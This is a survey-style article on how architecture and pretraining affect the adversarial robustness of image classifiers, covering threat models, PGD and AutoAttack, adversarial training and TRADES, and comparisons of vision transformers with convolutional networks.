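# How architecture and pretraining affect the adversarial robustness of image models

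## Adversarial perturbations, image-model families and pretraining methods

An image classifier is a trained program that assigns a label, such as "panda", to a picture. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a model misclassify it. Classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs often fail on perturbed ones, even when the change is too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew attention to this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they searched for hardly perceptible changes that raised a network's prediction error. The same changes could also fool a second network trained on different images.

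Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes. It may depend on the model's architecture (the types of layers and how they are arranged), its size, and its pretraining, which is the initial training on a large, general collection of images before the model is adapted to a specific task. Since 2020, models that rely on self-attention have partly replaced convolutional networks, and pretraining without class labels has partly replaced pretraining with them. However, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) benchmarked pretrained models that were then trained to resist attacks on new tasks, and found that convolutional networks pretrained with labels were often the most robust.

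### Threat models, norms and robust accuracy

"Robust" has no meaning until somebody states what the attacker may do. That statement is the threat model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give its usual form: starting from a correctly classified image x, the attacker may submit any image z whose distance from x is at most ε and whose pixel values stay in the valid range from 0 to 1. The distance is normally one of three norms of the difference δ = z − x:

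- ℓ∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value. The attacker may touch every value in the image, but none by more than ε.
- ℓ2 = √(Σ δᵢ²), the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- ℓ1 = Σ |δᵢ|, the total change. The attacker may spend the whole budget on a handful of pixels.

A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, and image files usually store each as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to 4 on this scale. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses this limit, along with an ℓ2 limit of 2 and an ℓ1 limit of 75.

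These limits define different kinds of attack, so they can't be ranked from mild to severe. Changing every value of a 224×224 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 length of about 2,361, far outside both of the other limits. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 is well within the ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits but is about 64 times the ℓ∞ limit. A model trained to withstand perturbations under one norm can remain vulnerable under another, so some studies also measure robustness to unseen attacks, which is accuracy under perturbation types not included in training.

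The threat model also covers what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or prepares the perturbation on a different model and relies on it also fooling the target. The attacker can make a new perturbation for each image or a single "universal" one for the whole dataset. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) used both kinds.

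Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε. Clean accuracy is the same share with no attack. An image that the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) shows that robust error equals clean error plus "boundary error", the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

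### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained the vulnerability with a linear model, which is much simpler than a neural network. The model computes a score s = Σ wᵢxᵢ, whose sign decides between two classes. A perturbation δ shifts the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. If each input value can change by at most ε, an attacker raises the score most by adding ε to the values with positive weights and subtracting ε from those with negative weights. Reversing these changes lowers it most. In both cases all the terms wᵢδᵢ have the same sign, so the size of the shift is ε Σ|wᵢ|, or ε‖w‖₁.

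For example, if the image has 150,528 values, every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and ε is 4/255 (about 0.0157), then ‖w‖₁ is about 150.5 and the worst perturbation shifts the score by about 2.4. If the attacker instead picks the signs at random, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.006. Both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount, but the worst one shifts the score about 388 times as far. This ratio grows with resolution because the worst-case shift is proportional to the number of values, while the typical random shift is proportional only to its square root.

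Whether 2.4 is enough to change the label depends on the score of the clean image. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the perturbation that turns a score s into −s: each value moves by 2|s|/‖w‖₁ against the sign of s. For an image with a score of 1, this is about 3.4 steps out of 255; for a score of 10, it is 34 steps, which a viewer would probably notice. High dimension therefore makes small attacks possible only on images whose score is small relative to ‖w‖₁.

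The worst shift in the same score also depends on the choice of norm. It is about 0.78 under the ℓ2 limit of 2, but only 0.075 under the ℓ1 limit of 75. This ordering holds because the weights are spread evenly. If all the weight were on one pixel value, the ℓ∞ attack would be the weakest.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same argument to apply. One of their control experiments supports this. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network misclassified 89.4% of adversarially perturbed images. Training on digits with random noise of the same size as the perturbations added to every pixel only reduced the error to 86.2%, while training on adversarial perturbations reduced it to 17.9%.

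### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

For a deep network no formula gives the worst perturbation, so the attacker has to search for it. The search needs a loss L(f(x), y), a number that rises as the model f does worse on the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which way to move each value. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many smaller ones:

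xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the permitted set. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not find much better perturbations than PGD.

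For their own model, the conjecture held up reasonably well. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 47.04% to 44.04% when Croce and Hein attacked it with stronger tools. Many other defences did much worse. Published figures can fall like this because an image counts as robust when the attack fails, and an attack can fail even though a successful perturbation exists. Every published figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and weaker attacks give looser bounds.

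Croce and Hein traced PGD's failures to two causes. The first is its fixed step size, which can leave the search stuck at a mediocre point however many steps it takes. The second is the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the model's output scores by a large constant causes this without changing its decisions, so a model can look robust merely because its scores are large.

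Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a PGD variant on cross-entropy that starts with a step of 2ε and halves it whenever progress stalls;
- the same variant on a different loss, the gap between the correct label's score and a rival's divided by a spread of the top scores, so that rescaling has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
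- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Using varied attacks matters more than the strength of any single one. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, the cross-entropy attack left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while the attack with the rescaled loss left none. Against another, FAB did not lower accuracy, while Square Attack cut it from 79.28% to 20.44%.

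For 48 of 49 published defences without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Even sound models scored lower, including a robust ImageNet model that fell from 33.38% to 27.6%. Two architectures often differ by a few points, so comparing them with only a weak attack can rank the less robust one higher. For this reason, the public leaderboard RobustBench scores its entries with AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counted more than 120 defended models on it.

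### Adversarial training and TRADES

The most dependable defence is to train on the attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, S is the set of perturbations the threat model allows, and E is the average over training images. The inner maximisation is the attack, usually about ten steps of PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, but on the perturbed images. Because the model keeps changing, the attack has to be rerun on every batch, and with ten attack steps, training takes roughly ten times as much compute. When the loss is cross-entropy on the perturbed images alone, the method is called classic adversarial training.

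Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES, which keeps the clean images in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. In the second, D measures how far the prediction on a perturbed image x′ is from the prediction on x, so the term penalises any change in prediction within the permitted set, whatever the label. The weight β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. With a small residual network on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

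Implementations of TRADES differ in how they search for x′. The original searches for the x′ that moves the prediction furthest from the clean prediction. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* searches for the x′ with the highest cross-entropy on the true label, as it does for classic adversarial training. It takes D to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Using the same search for both methods isolates the effect of the loss, but the version of TRADES tested is slightly different from the original.

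### Convolutional, attention-based and hybrid models

A convolution computes each output value as a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood, such as 3×3 positions, and slides the same weights across the whole image. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A convolutional network can combine information from distant parts of the image only after many layers.

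*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applies self-attention to image patches. It cuts the image into squares of, say, 16×16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for a 224×224 image, and turns each into a vector. A self-attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each vector. The output for patch i is a weighted average of all the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. The weights aᵢⱼ come from a softmax over the products qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the key vectors. Every patch can therefore draw on every other in the first layer. The weights aᵢⱼ depend on the image, whereas the weights of a convolution are fixed after training.

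| Model | Type | Design |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 50 layers, mostly 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions, with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | A ResNet rebuilt along the lines of Swin, with 7×7 convolutions and no attention |
| ViT | Attention-based | The original vision transformer; attention among all patches in every layer |
| DeiT | Attention-based | The ViT design with a training recipe that works on ImageNet-1k alone |
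| Swin | Attention-based | Attention inside local windows that shift between layers; resolution falls in stages |
| CoAtNet | Hybrid | Convolution in the early stages, attention in the later ones |

The model families overlap more than the table suggests. Swin's local windows bring back much of what a convolution does, and Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built ConvNeXt by changing a ResNet-50 step by step until it resembled Swin in everything but attention. They first retrained the ResNet-50 with a recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin, with 300 passes over the data instead of 90, a newer optimiser and heavier distortion of the training images. That alone raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. The main architectural changes then raised it to 81.4%, just above the small Swin, so about half of the gain came from the recipe. Differences in accuracy or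 robustness between an old ResNet and a new transformer may therefore reflect their training recipes as well as their architectures.

### Pretraining objectives and datasets

Pretraining produces a backbone, the part of the model that turns an image into a vector of features. To use it on a new task, engineers attach a new classification layer and either update all the weights (full fine-tuning) or train only the new layer (linear probing).

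In supervised pretraining, the backbone learns to predict human-assigned class labels. Self-supervised pretraining uses images without labels. Contrastive learning, as in SimCLR and MoCo, makes two altered copies of an image, such as different crops, and trains the network to give them similar vectors while pushing the vectors of other images away. Without that push, the network could satisfy the objective by giving every image the same vector. Self-distillation, as in DINO, trains a student network to match a teacher network's output on a different view of the same image, without comparing it to other images. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. This asymmetry, with some adjustments to the teacher's output, keeps the networks from producing the same output for every image. Masked-image modelling, as in MAE, hides most of an image's patches and trains the model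 to reconstruct them from the rest.

CLIP is an image-text pretraining method that trains an image network and a text network together, so that each image's vector is close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* classifies this as multimodal self-supervision because nobody assigns classes to the images, though a caption contains much of the information that a label would.

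Each pretraining objective is usually used with a particular dataset. ImageNet-1k has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and its parent collection, called ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-22k, has 14 million in about 21,000. LAION-2B has about two billion captioned images from the web, and many openly available CLIP models were trained on it. The amount of data matters more for some architectures than for others. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViT scored a few points below ResNets of similar size when trained on ImageNet-1k without strong regularisation, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 million to 300 million images. A CLIP model's robustness might come from the captions, the two billion images or the architecture, and testing that model alone cannot separate these causes.

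### What each design of study can answer

Some studies attack released backbones without retraining them and measure how far accuracy falls. This can show how vulnerable the models in actual use are, and it takes little enough compute to cover many models. However, released models differ in training recipe, data and size all at once, so these studies cannot identify what causes differences in robustness. Other studies train a convolutional and an attention-based model with the same data, recipe and approximate size, which can test whether architecture makes a difference by itself. This training takes a lot of compute, and these studies tend to cover few models.

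Studies of large-scale adversarial training vary model size and data volume but keep the defence the same. They can show whether robustness is still rising with scale and whether the ranking of architectures changes. For pretraining, the cleanest comparison fixes the architecture and changes only the objective, for example by training with or without labels. Studies of robust pretraining use adversarial training during pretraining, then measure how much robustness remains after fine-tuning on a new task.

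Robust fine-tuning benchmarks start from many backbones and fine-tune each on a new task with adversarial training or TRADES. They help in choosing a backbone when the task has few images and the model must withstand attack. The backbones may rank differently after fine-tuning, since a model that fails immediately when attacked beforehand may still be an excellent starting point. Theoretical work can prove why a kind of layer or objective should help or hurt robustness in a simplified model such as the linear score, but experiments are needed to test whether the simplification holds for a network with 90 million weights.

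## Attacks on released convolutional and attention-based models

The claim that transformers resist adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks dates from 2021. Vision transformers (ViTs) had only recently been released, and the easiest way to test them was to download the weights and attack them alongside some ResNets. None of these models had gone through adversarial training. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi et al., 2021) found that ViTs kept far more of their accuracy under attack than convolutional networks did. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) found the two equally vulnerable. Most of the disagreement comes from ε, the largest change an attack may make to the image. The highest ε in Shao and colleagues' main tests was about a sixth of the one Mahmood and colleagues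 used on ImageNet.

Some of the claim's reputation comes from a different kind of test. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compared ViT with BiT (Big Transfer), a family of enlarged ResNets that also start from large-scale pretraining. One ViT reached 28.1% accuracy on a set of "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. This was 4.3 times the accuracy of a comparable BiT. Nobody optimised these photographs against the model, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who has the model's gradients.

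### Robust accuracy at very small ε

Shao and colleagues tested each model as its designers had released it, because they thought a shared training recipe could favour some models over others. Bai and colleagues, also in 2021, instead trained both families with the same settings. Shao and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with 40-step PGD and with AutoAttack, at ℓ∞ limits from 0.001 to 0.01 (about 0.25 to 2.5 steps on the 255-step scale).

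| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet-1k | 77.7% | 48.9% | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| Swin-S | ImageNet-1k | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | ImageNet-1k | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
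| VGG16 (convolutional) | ImageNet-1k | 71.6% | 26.3% | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1k | 70.0% | 24.9% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | ImageNet-1k | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% |

At the smallest ε, the plain ViTs do much better than the convolutional networks. The paper's headline comparison shows an even wider gap, 59.8% for ViTs against 16.7% for convolutional networks, but the 59.8% comes from a ViT trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. This method looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and none of the convolutional networks in the comparison were trained with it.

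Swin's ranking depends on the attack. Swin-S scores 15 points higher than ResNet-18 under PGD but more than six points lower under AutoAttack. The other three Swin sizes score between 2.4% and 6.8% under AutoAttack, so all four fall below ResNet-18. Shao and colleagues attribute this to Swin's local attention windows, which make it more like a convolutional network. ConvNeXt-S, which has no attention, also drops much further than the older networks when AutoAttack replaces PGD, so whatever makes PGD overestimate these models' robustness isn't specific to attention.

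PGD also overestimated the ViTs' robustness. At ε = 0.003, ViT-S/16 had 24.6% robust accuracy under PGD but only 6.0% under AutoAttack. Shao and colleagues had checked that PGD's loss levelled off as they added steps, and concluded that poor optimisation did not explain ViT's advantage. But the loss can level off at a poor local optimum, and for almost a fifth of the images AutoAttack found successful perturbations that PGD had missed. The ViTs were still more robust than the ResNets under AutoAttack, though at this ε only by about six points.

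Shao and colleagues filtered PGD's perturbations to keep only coarse or only fine patterns, and found that ViT-B/16's lead over ResNeXt-50 appeared with the fine ones. At ε = 0.01, accuracy under coarse patterns was 55.8% for ViT-B/16 and 59.0% for ResNeXt-50. Under fine patterns, it was 33.4% and 3.3%. When ViT-B/16 took its inputs from a ResNet instead of raw image patches, its accuracy under fine patterns fell to 7.3%.

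### How the gap changes with ε

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, ran 20-step PGD at five limits, on ImageNet-style images from a 2017 competition. They reported the attack's success rate, counting every wrong answer, so subtracting it from 100% gives robust accuracy:

| ε, in steps out of 255 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-50 |
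|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 77.4% | 77.2% | 64.2% |
| 0.3 | 36.4% | 39.9% | 13.7% |
| 0.5 | 13.5% | 19.1% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under attack, ViT-B/16 is more accurate than ResNet-50 by 13 percentage points at a perturbation size of 0.1 steps, 23 points at 0.3 steps, and 2 points at one step. By three steps, neither model has enough accuracy left to compare.

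The same study's results with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, help to explain this shape. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.468 for ViT-B/16 and 0.371 for ResNet-50, so the transformer's decision boundary lay about a quarter further away. A difference this modest determines whether an attack succeeds on many images when ε is close to these distances, but on almost none when ε is several times larger. Benchmarks of adversarially trained models use an ℓ2 limit of 2, which is more than four times the average distance for either model.

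At the usual ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, convolutional and attention-based models both have close to zero accuracy. This follows from tests at smaller limits, because an attacker with a larger ε can still use every smaller perturbation. At ε = 0.01, or 2.55/255, no model in the study by Shao and colleagues had more than 0.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Mahmood and colleagues attacked ViTs, BiTs and ordinary ResNets at larger limits of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. C&W and the step-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack uses reduced every model's accuracy to 0.0%.

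Image files store pixel values in whole steps, so saving an image erases any change smaller than half a step. The limits where the ViTs' lead is largest, ε = 0.001 and 0.1 and 0.3 steps, are all below that threshold. An attacker can use such small perturbations when feeding numbers straight into the model, but not when submitting an ordinary image file. The smallest change a file can hold is one full step, and at that limit ViT-B/16 keeps 2.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for ResNet-50.

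Benz and colleagues also noticed that the ranking could reverse at the bottom of the range. At 0.1 steps the attack succeeded on 41.1% of images for Mixer-L/16, which mixes patches with fully connected layers instead of attention, and on 35.8% for ResNet-50. But these figures include images the models had misclassified before any attack, 20% for Mixer-L/16 and 7% for ResNet-50. Among images each model had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 26% for Mixer-L/16 and 31% for ResNet-50, so the reversal comes from Mixer-L/16's lower clean accuracy.

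### Misleading gradients and other attacks

The choice of attack can change the ranking as much as ε does. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues found that the largest BiT kept 85.2% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack, while ViT-L/16 kept 56.3%. By that measure, the convolutional model would be much more robust. Under PGD at the same ε, their accuracies were 0.0% and 1.2%. FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image for its whole step, and where the loss surface curves, that gradient soon points in the wrong direction.

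Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the widest range of threat models. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly, which removes the effect of clean accuracy. Their abstract declares ViTs and their variants more robust than convolutional networks, but the individual results are more mixed:

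- Under ℓ∞ PGD at 1/255, the small ViT-S/16 did best. The ResNets were about level with ViT-L/16 and better than ViT-B/16.
- Under ℓ2 PGD with a limit of 2, the best models were transformers with extra modules for local detail. Plain ViTs came next, ahead of the ResNets.
- Under ℓ1 PGD with a limit of 400, ViT-L/16 and two of the modified transformers did best.
- An ℓ0 attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, fooled every model on every image. It had to change more pixels for the convolutional networks than for the plain ViTs, so by the attack's own measure the convolutional networks were harder to fool.

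The PGD attack in these tests was also fairly weak. It took ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel starting from its clean value reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. Under AutoAttack, averaged over limits of 1, 2 and 4 steps, ViT-S/16 was again more robust.

ViT's lead persists under attacks that don't use gradients, so misleading gradients are unlikely to be the whole explanation for it. Benz and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted label and gradually shortens a perturbation that already works, on 100 images. The final perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50. These are many times longer than the ones that C&W found with gradients, so the attack was far from the true boundary of either model. Another query attack, with an ℓ2 limit of 5, fooled ViT-B/16 on 91% of images and ResNet-50 on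 94%, but needed an average of 1,307 queries for ViT-B/16 and 743 for ResNet-50.

Certification does not depend on the strength of a particular attack. Shao and colleagues placed a denoiser in front of each model and took the most common label over many noisy copies of an image. The margin of the vote gives an ℓ2 radius within which, with high probability, no perturbation can change the answer. At a radius of 0.5, ViT-S/16 had a certified accuracy of 39.7%, ConvNeXt-S 34.8% and ResNet-50 26.8%. These figures depend on the denoiser and the noise as well as the model. With noise but no attack, ViT-S/16 was 17 points ahead of ResNet-50, so the certified gap largely reflects how accurate each model is under random noise.

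Neither convolutional nor attention-based models were clearly more robust to universal perturbations when the attacker had the weights. With perturbations limited to 10/255, Benz and colleagues reported attack success rates of 93.9% for ViT-B/16, 84.8% for ViT-L/16 and 91.9% for ResNet-50.

### Transfer between families and the ensemble defence

A perturbation made for one model often fools another of the same family, but much less often fools one from a different family. Mahmood and colleagues measured this on images that both models in a pair classified correctly, and reported the best result from three attacks. On ImageNet, perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 86.7% of the time and ViT-L/16 only 18.8% of the time. Perturbations made on ViT-L/16 fooled ResNet-50 43.7% of the time. Benz and colleagues also found that perturbations transferred better from a ViT to a ResNet than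 the reverse. With perturbations limited to 16/255, ResNet-50 misclassified 31.7% of images perturbed using ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 misclassified 17.7% of images perturbed using ResNet-50, and about half of those errors were on images it gets wrong even without the perturbation.

How well adversarial examples transfer between models may depend on shared pretraining as well as shared architecture. On CIFAR-10, perturbations made on a BiT fooled ResNet-56 only 7.0% of the time, although both models are convolutional. Perturbations made on ViT-L/16, which uses attention, fooled the same BiT 42.5% of the time. The ViTs and BiTs had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and the ResNets had not.

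Mahmood and colleagues built a defence that relies on adversarial examples transferring poorly between ViT and BiT models. For each image, it picks either a ViT or a BiT at random as the classifier. On ImageNet, a perturbation made for the ViT always fools the ViT but fools the BiT only 26.3% of the time, so it should succeed about 63% of the time on average. Robust accuracy would then be about 37%, compared with zero for the ViT alone.

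They then broke the defence themselves. Their self-attention gradient attack (SAGA) works on both models at once:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign( w₁ · g_BiT + w₂ · φ ⊙ g_ViT )

Here g_BiT and g_ViT are the gradients of the two models' losses, w₁ and w₂ are weights that the attacker chooses, φ is a map of how strongly the transformer attends to each part of the image, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where the two gradients conflict at a pixel, φ gives the transformer more influence over the areas it attends to most. SAGA succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 91.8% on ImageNet.

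PGD, C&W and AutoAttack all predate vision transformers, and their designers tuned them on convolutional networks, so the ViTs' lead at small ε might not hold against an attack adapted to transformers. SAGA is such an attack, but it can't test this because its map φ contains no negative values. When the target is a single transformer, multiplying the gradient by φ leaves its sign unchanged wherever φ is above zero, so SAGA takes the same steps there as an ordinary sign-gradient attack. In the released-model comparisons, AutoAttack produced the clearest reversal, on Swin, without any adaptation to attention.

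The random pair held up much better against attackers without the weights. Against RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels, with 10,000 queries per image, the pair's robust accuracy was 66.5 points higher than a single model's on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points higher on ImageNet. When the attacker trained a substitute model on the full CIFAR-10 training set, using labels from the defence, the pair's robust accuracy was 57%. Part of the gain against RayS may come from the random choice itself, because RayS compares the predicted labels of similar images, and a system that switches models can give the same image two different labels.

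### Pretraining data, model size and training recipe

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, ran FGSM and PGD at ε = 1/255 on models pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, ViTs were vulnerable too, but were more robust than convolutional networks of comparable capacity when trained on enough data.

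Shao and colleagues concluded instead that pretraining on clean images does not improve robustness. Their evidence came from convolutional networks. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images scored 8.1%, while a ResNeXt-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k scored 13.2%. The conclusion may not hold for transformers. In Benz and colleagues' data, PGD at 0.3/255 changed about 71% of the initially correct answers from a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet-1k, but about 55% from the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

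Size has no consistent effect in these studies. ViT-S/16 is more robust than ViT-B/16, and ViT-L/16 falls between them. The two larger Swin models are less robust than the two smaller ones. Released models of different sizes often differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

The training recipe may be the largest confound. ViT-B/16, DeiT-B/16 and the ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation have essentially the same architecture, with 12 layers and 87 million weights. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, Shao and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 39.8%, 20.4% and 59.8%, respectively. The last two differ by 39 points, although both were trained only on ImageNet-1k. DeiT-B/16 is less than four points ahead of VGG16. A version of DeiT-B/16 that also learned from the outputs of a convolutional teacher reached 42.7%, about twice the original's accuracy.

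Which family looks more robust depends on which models are compared. DeiT-S/16 and ResNeXt-50 are similar in size and were trained on the same images, and the transformer scores higher, 30.2% to 13.2%. But the convolutional network scores higher, 15.9% to 7.9%, when Swin is compared with ConvNeXt, which Liu and colleagues designed as its counterpart without attention. Attacks on released weights show how a particular model behaves at a particular ε, which is what somebody deploying that model needs to know, but they don't show whether replacing convolution with attention would have made it more robust.

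## Convolutional and attention-based models trained under matched conditions

To find out whether attention itself makes a model more robust, researchers have to train convolutional and attention-based models themselves, at a similar size and with recipes as alike as possible. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) did this in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* with ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, and DeiT-S, which has about 22 million. Earlier studies had often compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B, which is more than three times as large. Bai and colleagues trained both of their models on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs, or passes over the data, and the two reached clean accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%.

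When model size and training length were matched, the transformer had only a small lead at tiny ε. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. Shao and colleagues had measured a 17-point gap between the released DeiT-S and ResNeXt-50. Both of the matched models scored 0.0% at the usual limit of 4/255, so Bai and colleagues had to use adversarial training to compare the families at that limit.

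### Activation functions and the tie between DeiT-S and ResNet-50

Each training perturbation was built with a single PGD step to save compute. At first DeiT-S was more robust, with 40.3% accuracy under 100-step PGD against 32.3% for ResNet-50. When ResNet-50 was then given parts of the transformer's recipe, the AdamW optimiser made its training collapse, and heavy augmentation (strong random alterations of the training images) made it unstable. Changing ResNet-50's activation function closed the gap.

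An activation function is a nonlinear function that a network applies to each value between layers. ResNets normally use ReLU, which is max(0, x), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. DeiT uses GELU, which is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. GELU has nearly the same shape as ReLU, but its slope changes smoothly. Adversarial training uses gradients both to build each perturbation and to update the weights, and a gradient predicts the effect of a small step better when the function is smooth.

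| Model | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The near-identical scores are partly a coincidence, because neither model was close to its limit. The DeiT-S architecture has since reached 44% with a better recipe. The two recipes still differed, since ResNet-50 was trained with SGD and light augmentation, and DeiT-S with AdamW and heavy augmentation. The experiment shows that a ResNet can match a transformer when each has a recipe that works for it, but not which would score higher if each had its best recipe.

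### Patch attacks and natural distribution shift

Bai and colleagues also tested the models that had not been adversarially trained on an attack that covers up to 10% of the image with four textured patches. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. This gap came from data augmentation. DeiT's training recipe includes RandAugment, which applies random distortions, Mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. CutMix resembles the attack, and adding it alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 49.1%, while adding both CutMix and RandAugment raised it to 52.4%.

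Natural distribution shift gave a different result. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural adversarial examples, DeiT-S scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%. The best recipe Bai and colleagues found for ResNet-50 raised its score only to 6.3%. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S's outputs scored 5.2%, while a DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 still scored 10.9%. They concluded that DeiT-S's advantage came from its attention-based design.

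*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) weakens the case for attention even on natural images, where it had looked strongest. The paper's redesigned ResNets, which have no attention, match or beat DeiT-S on several tests of distribution shift. They still trail on ImageNet-A at the normal resolution of 224×224, where the best of them scores 14.0% and DeiT-S scores 19.9%, but at 320×320 the gap shrinks to about one point. Much of the transformers' advantage on natural images therefore came from parts of their design other than attention.

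### Training recipes for robust transformers

When Bai and colleagues first trained DeiT-S adversarially with its ordinary recipe, the model reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. They judged that heavy augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the images too hard to learn from. They then increased the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs, which raised accuracy to about 44%. Training DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe also prevented the collapse, but that model scored 8.4 points lower under 100-step PGD.

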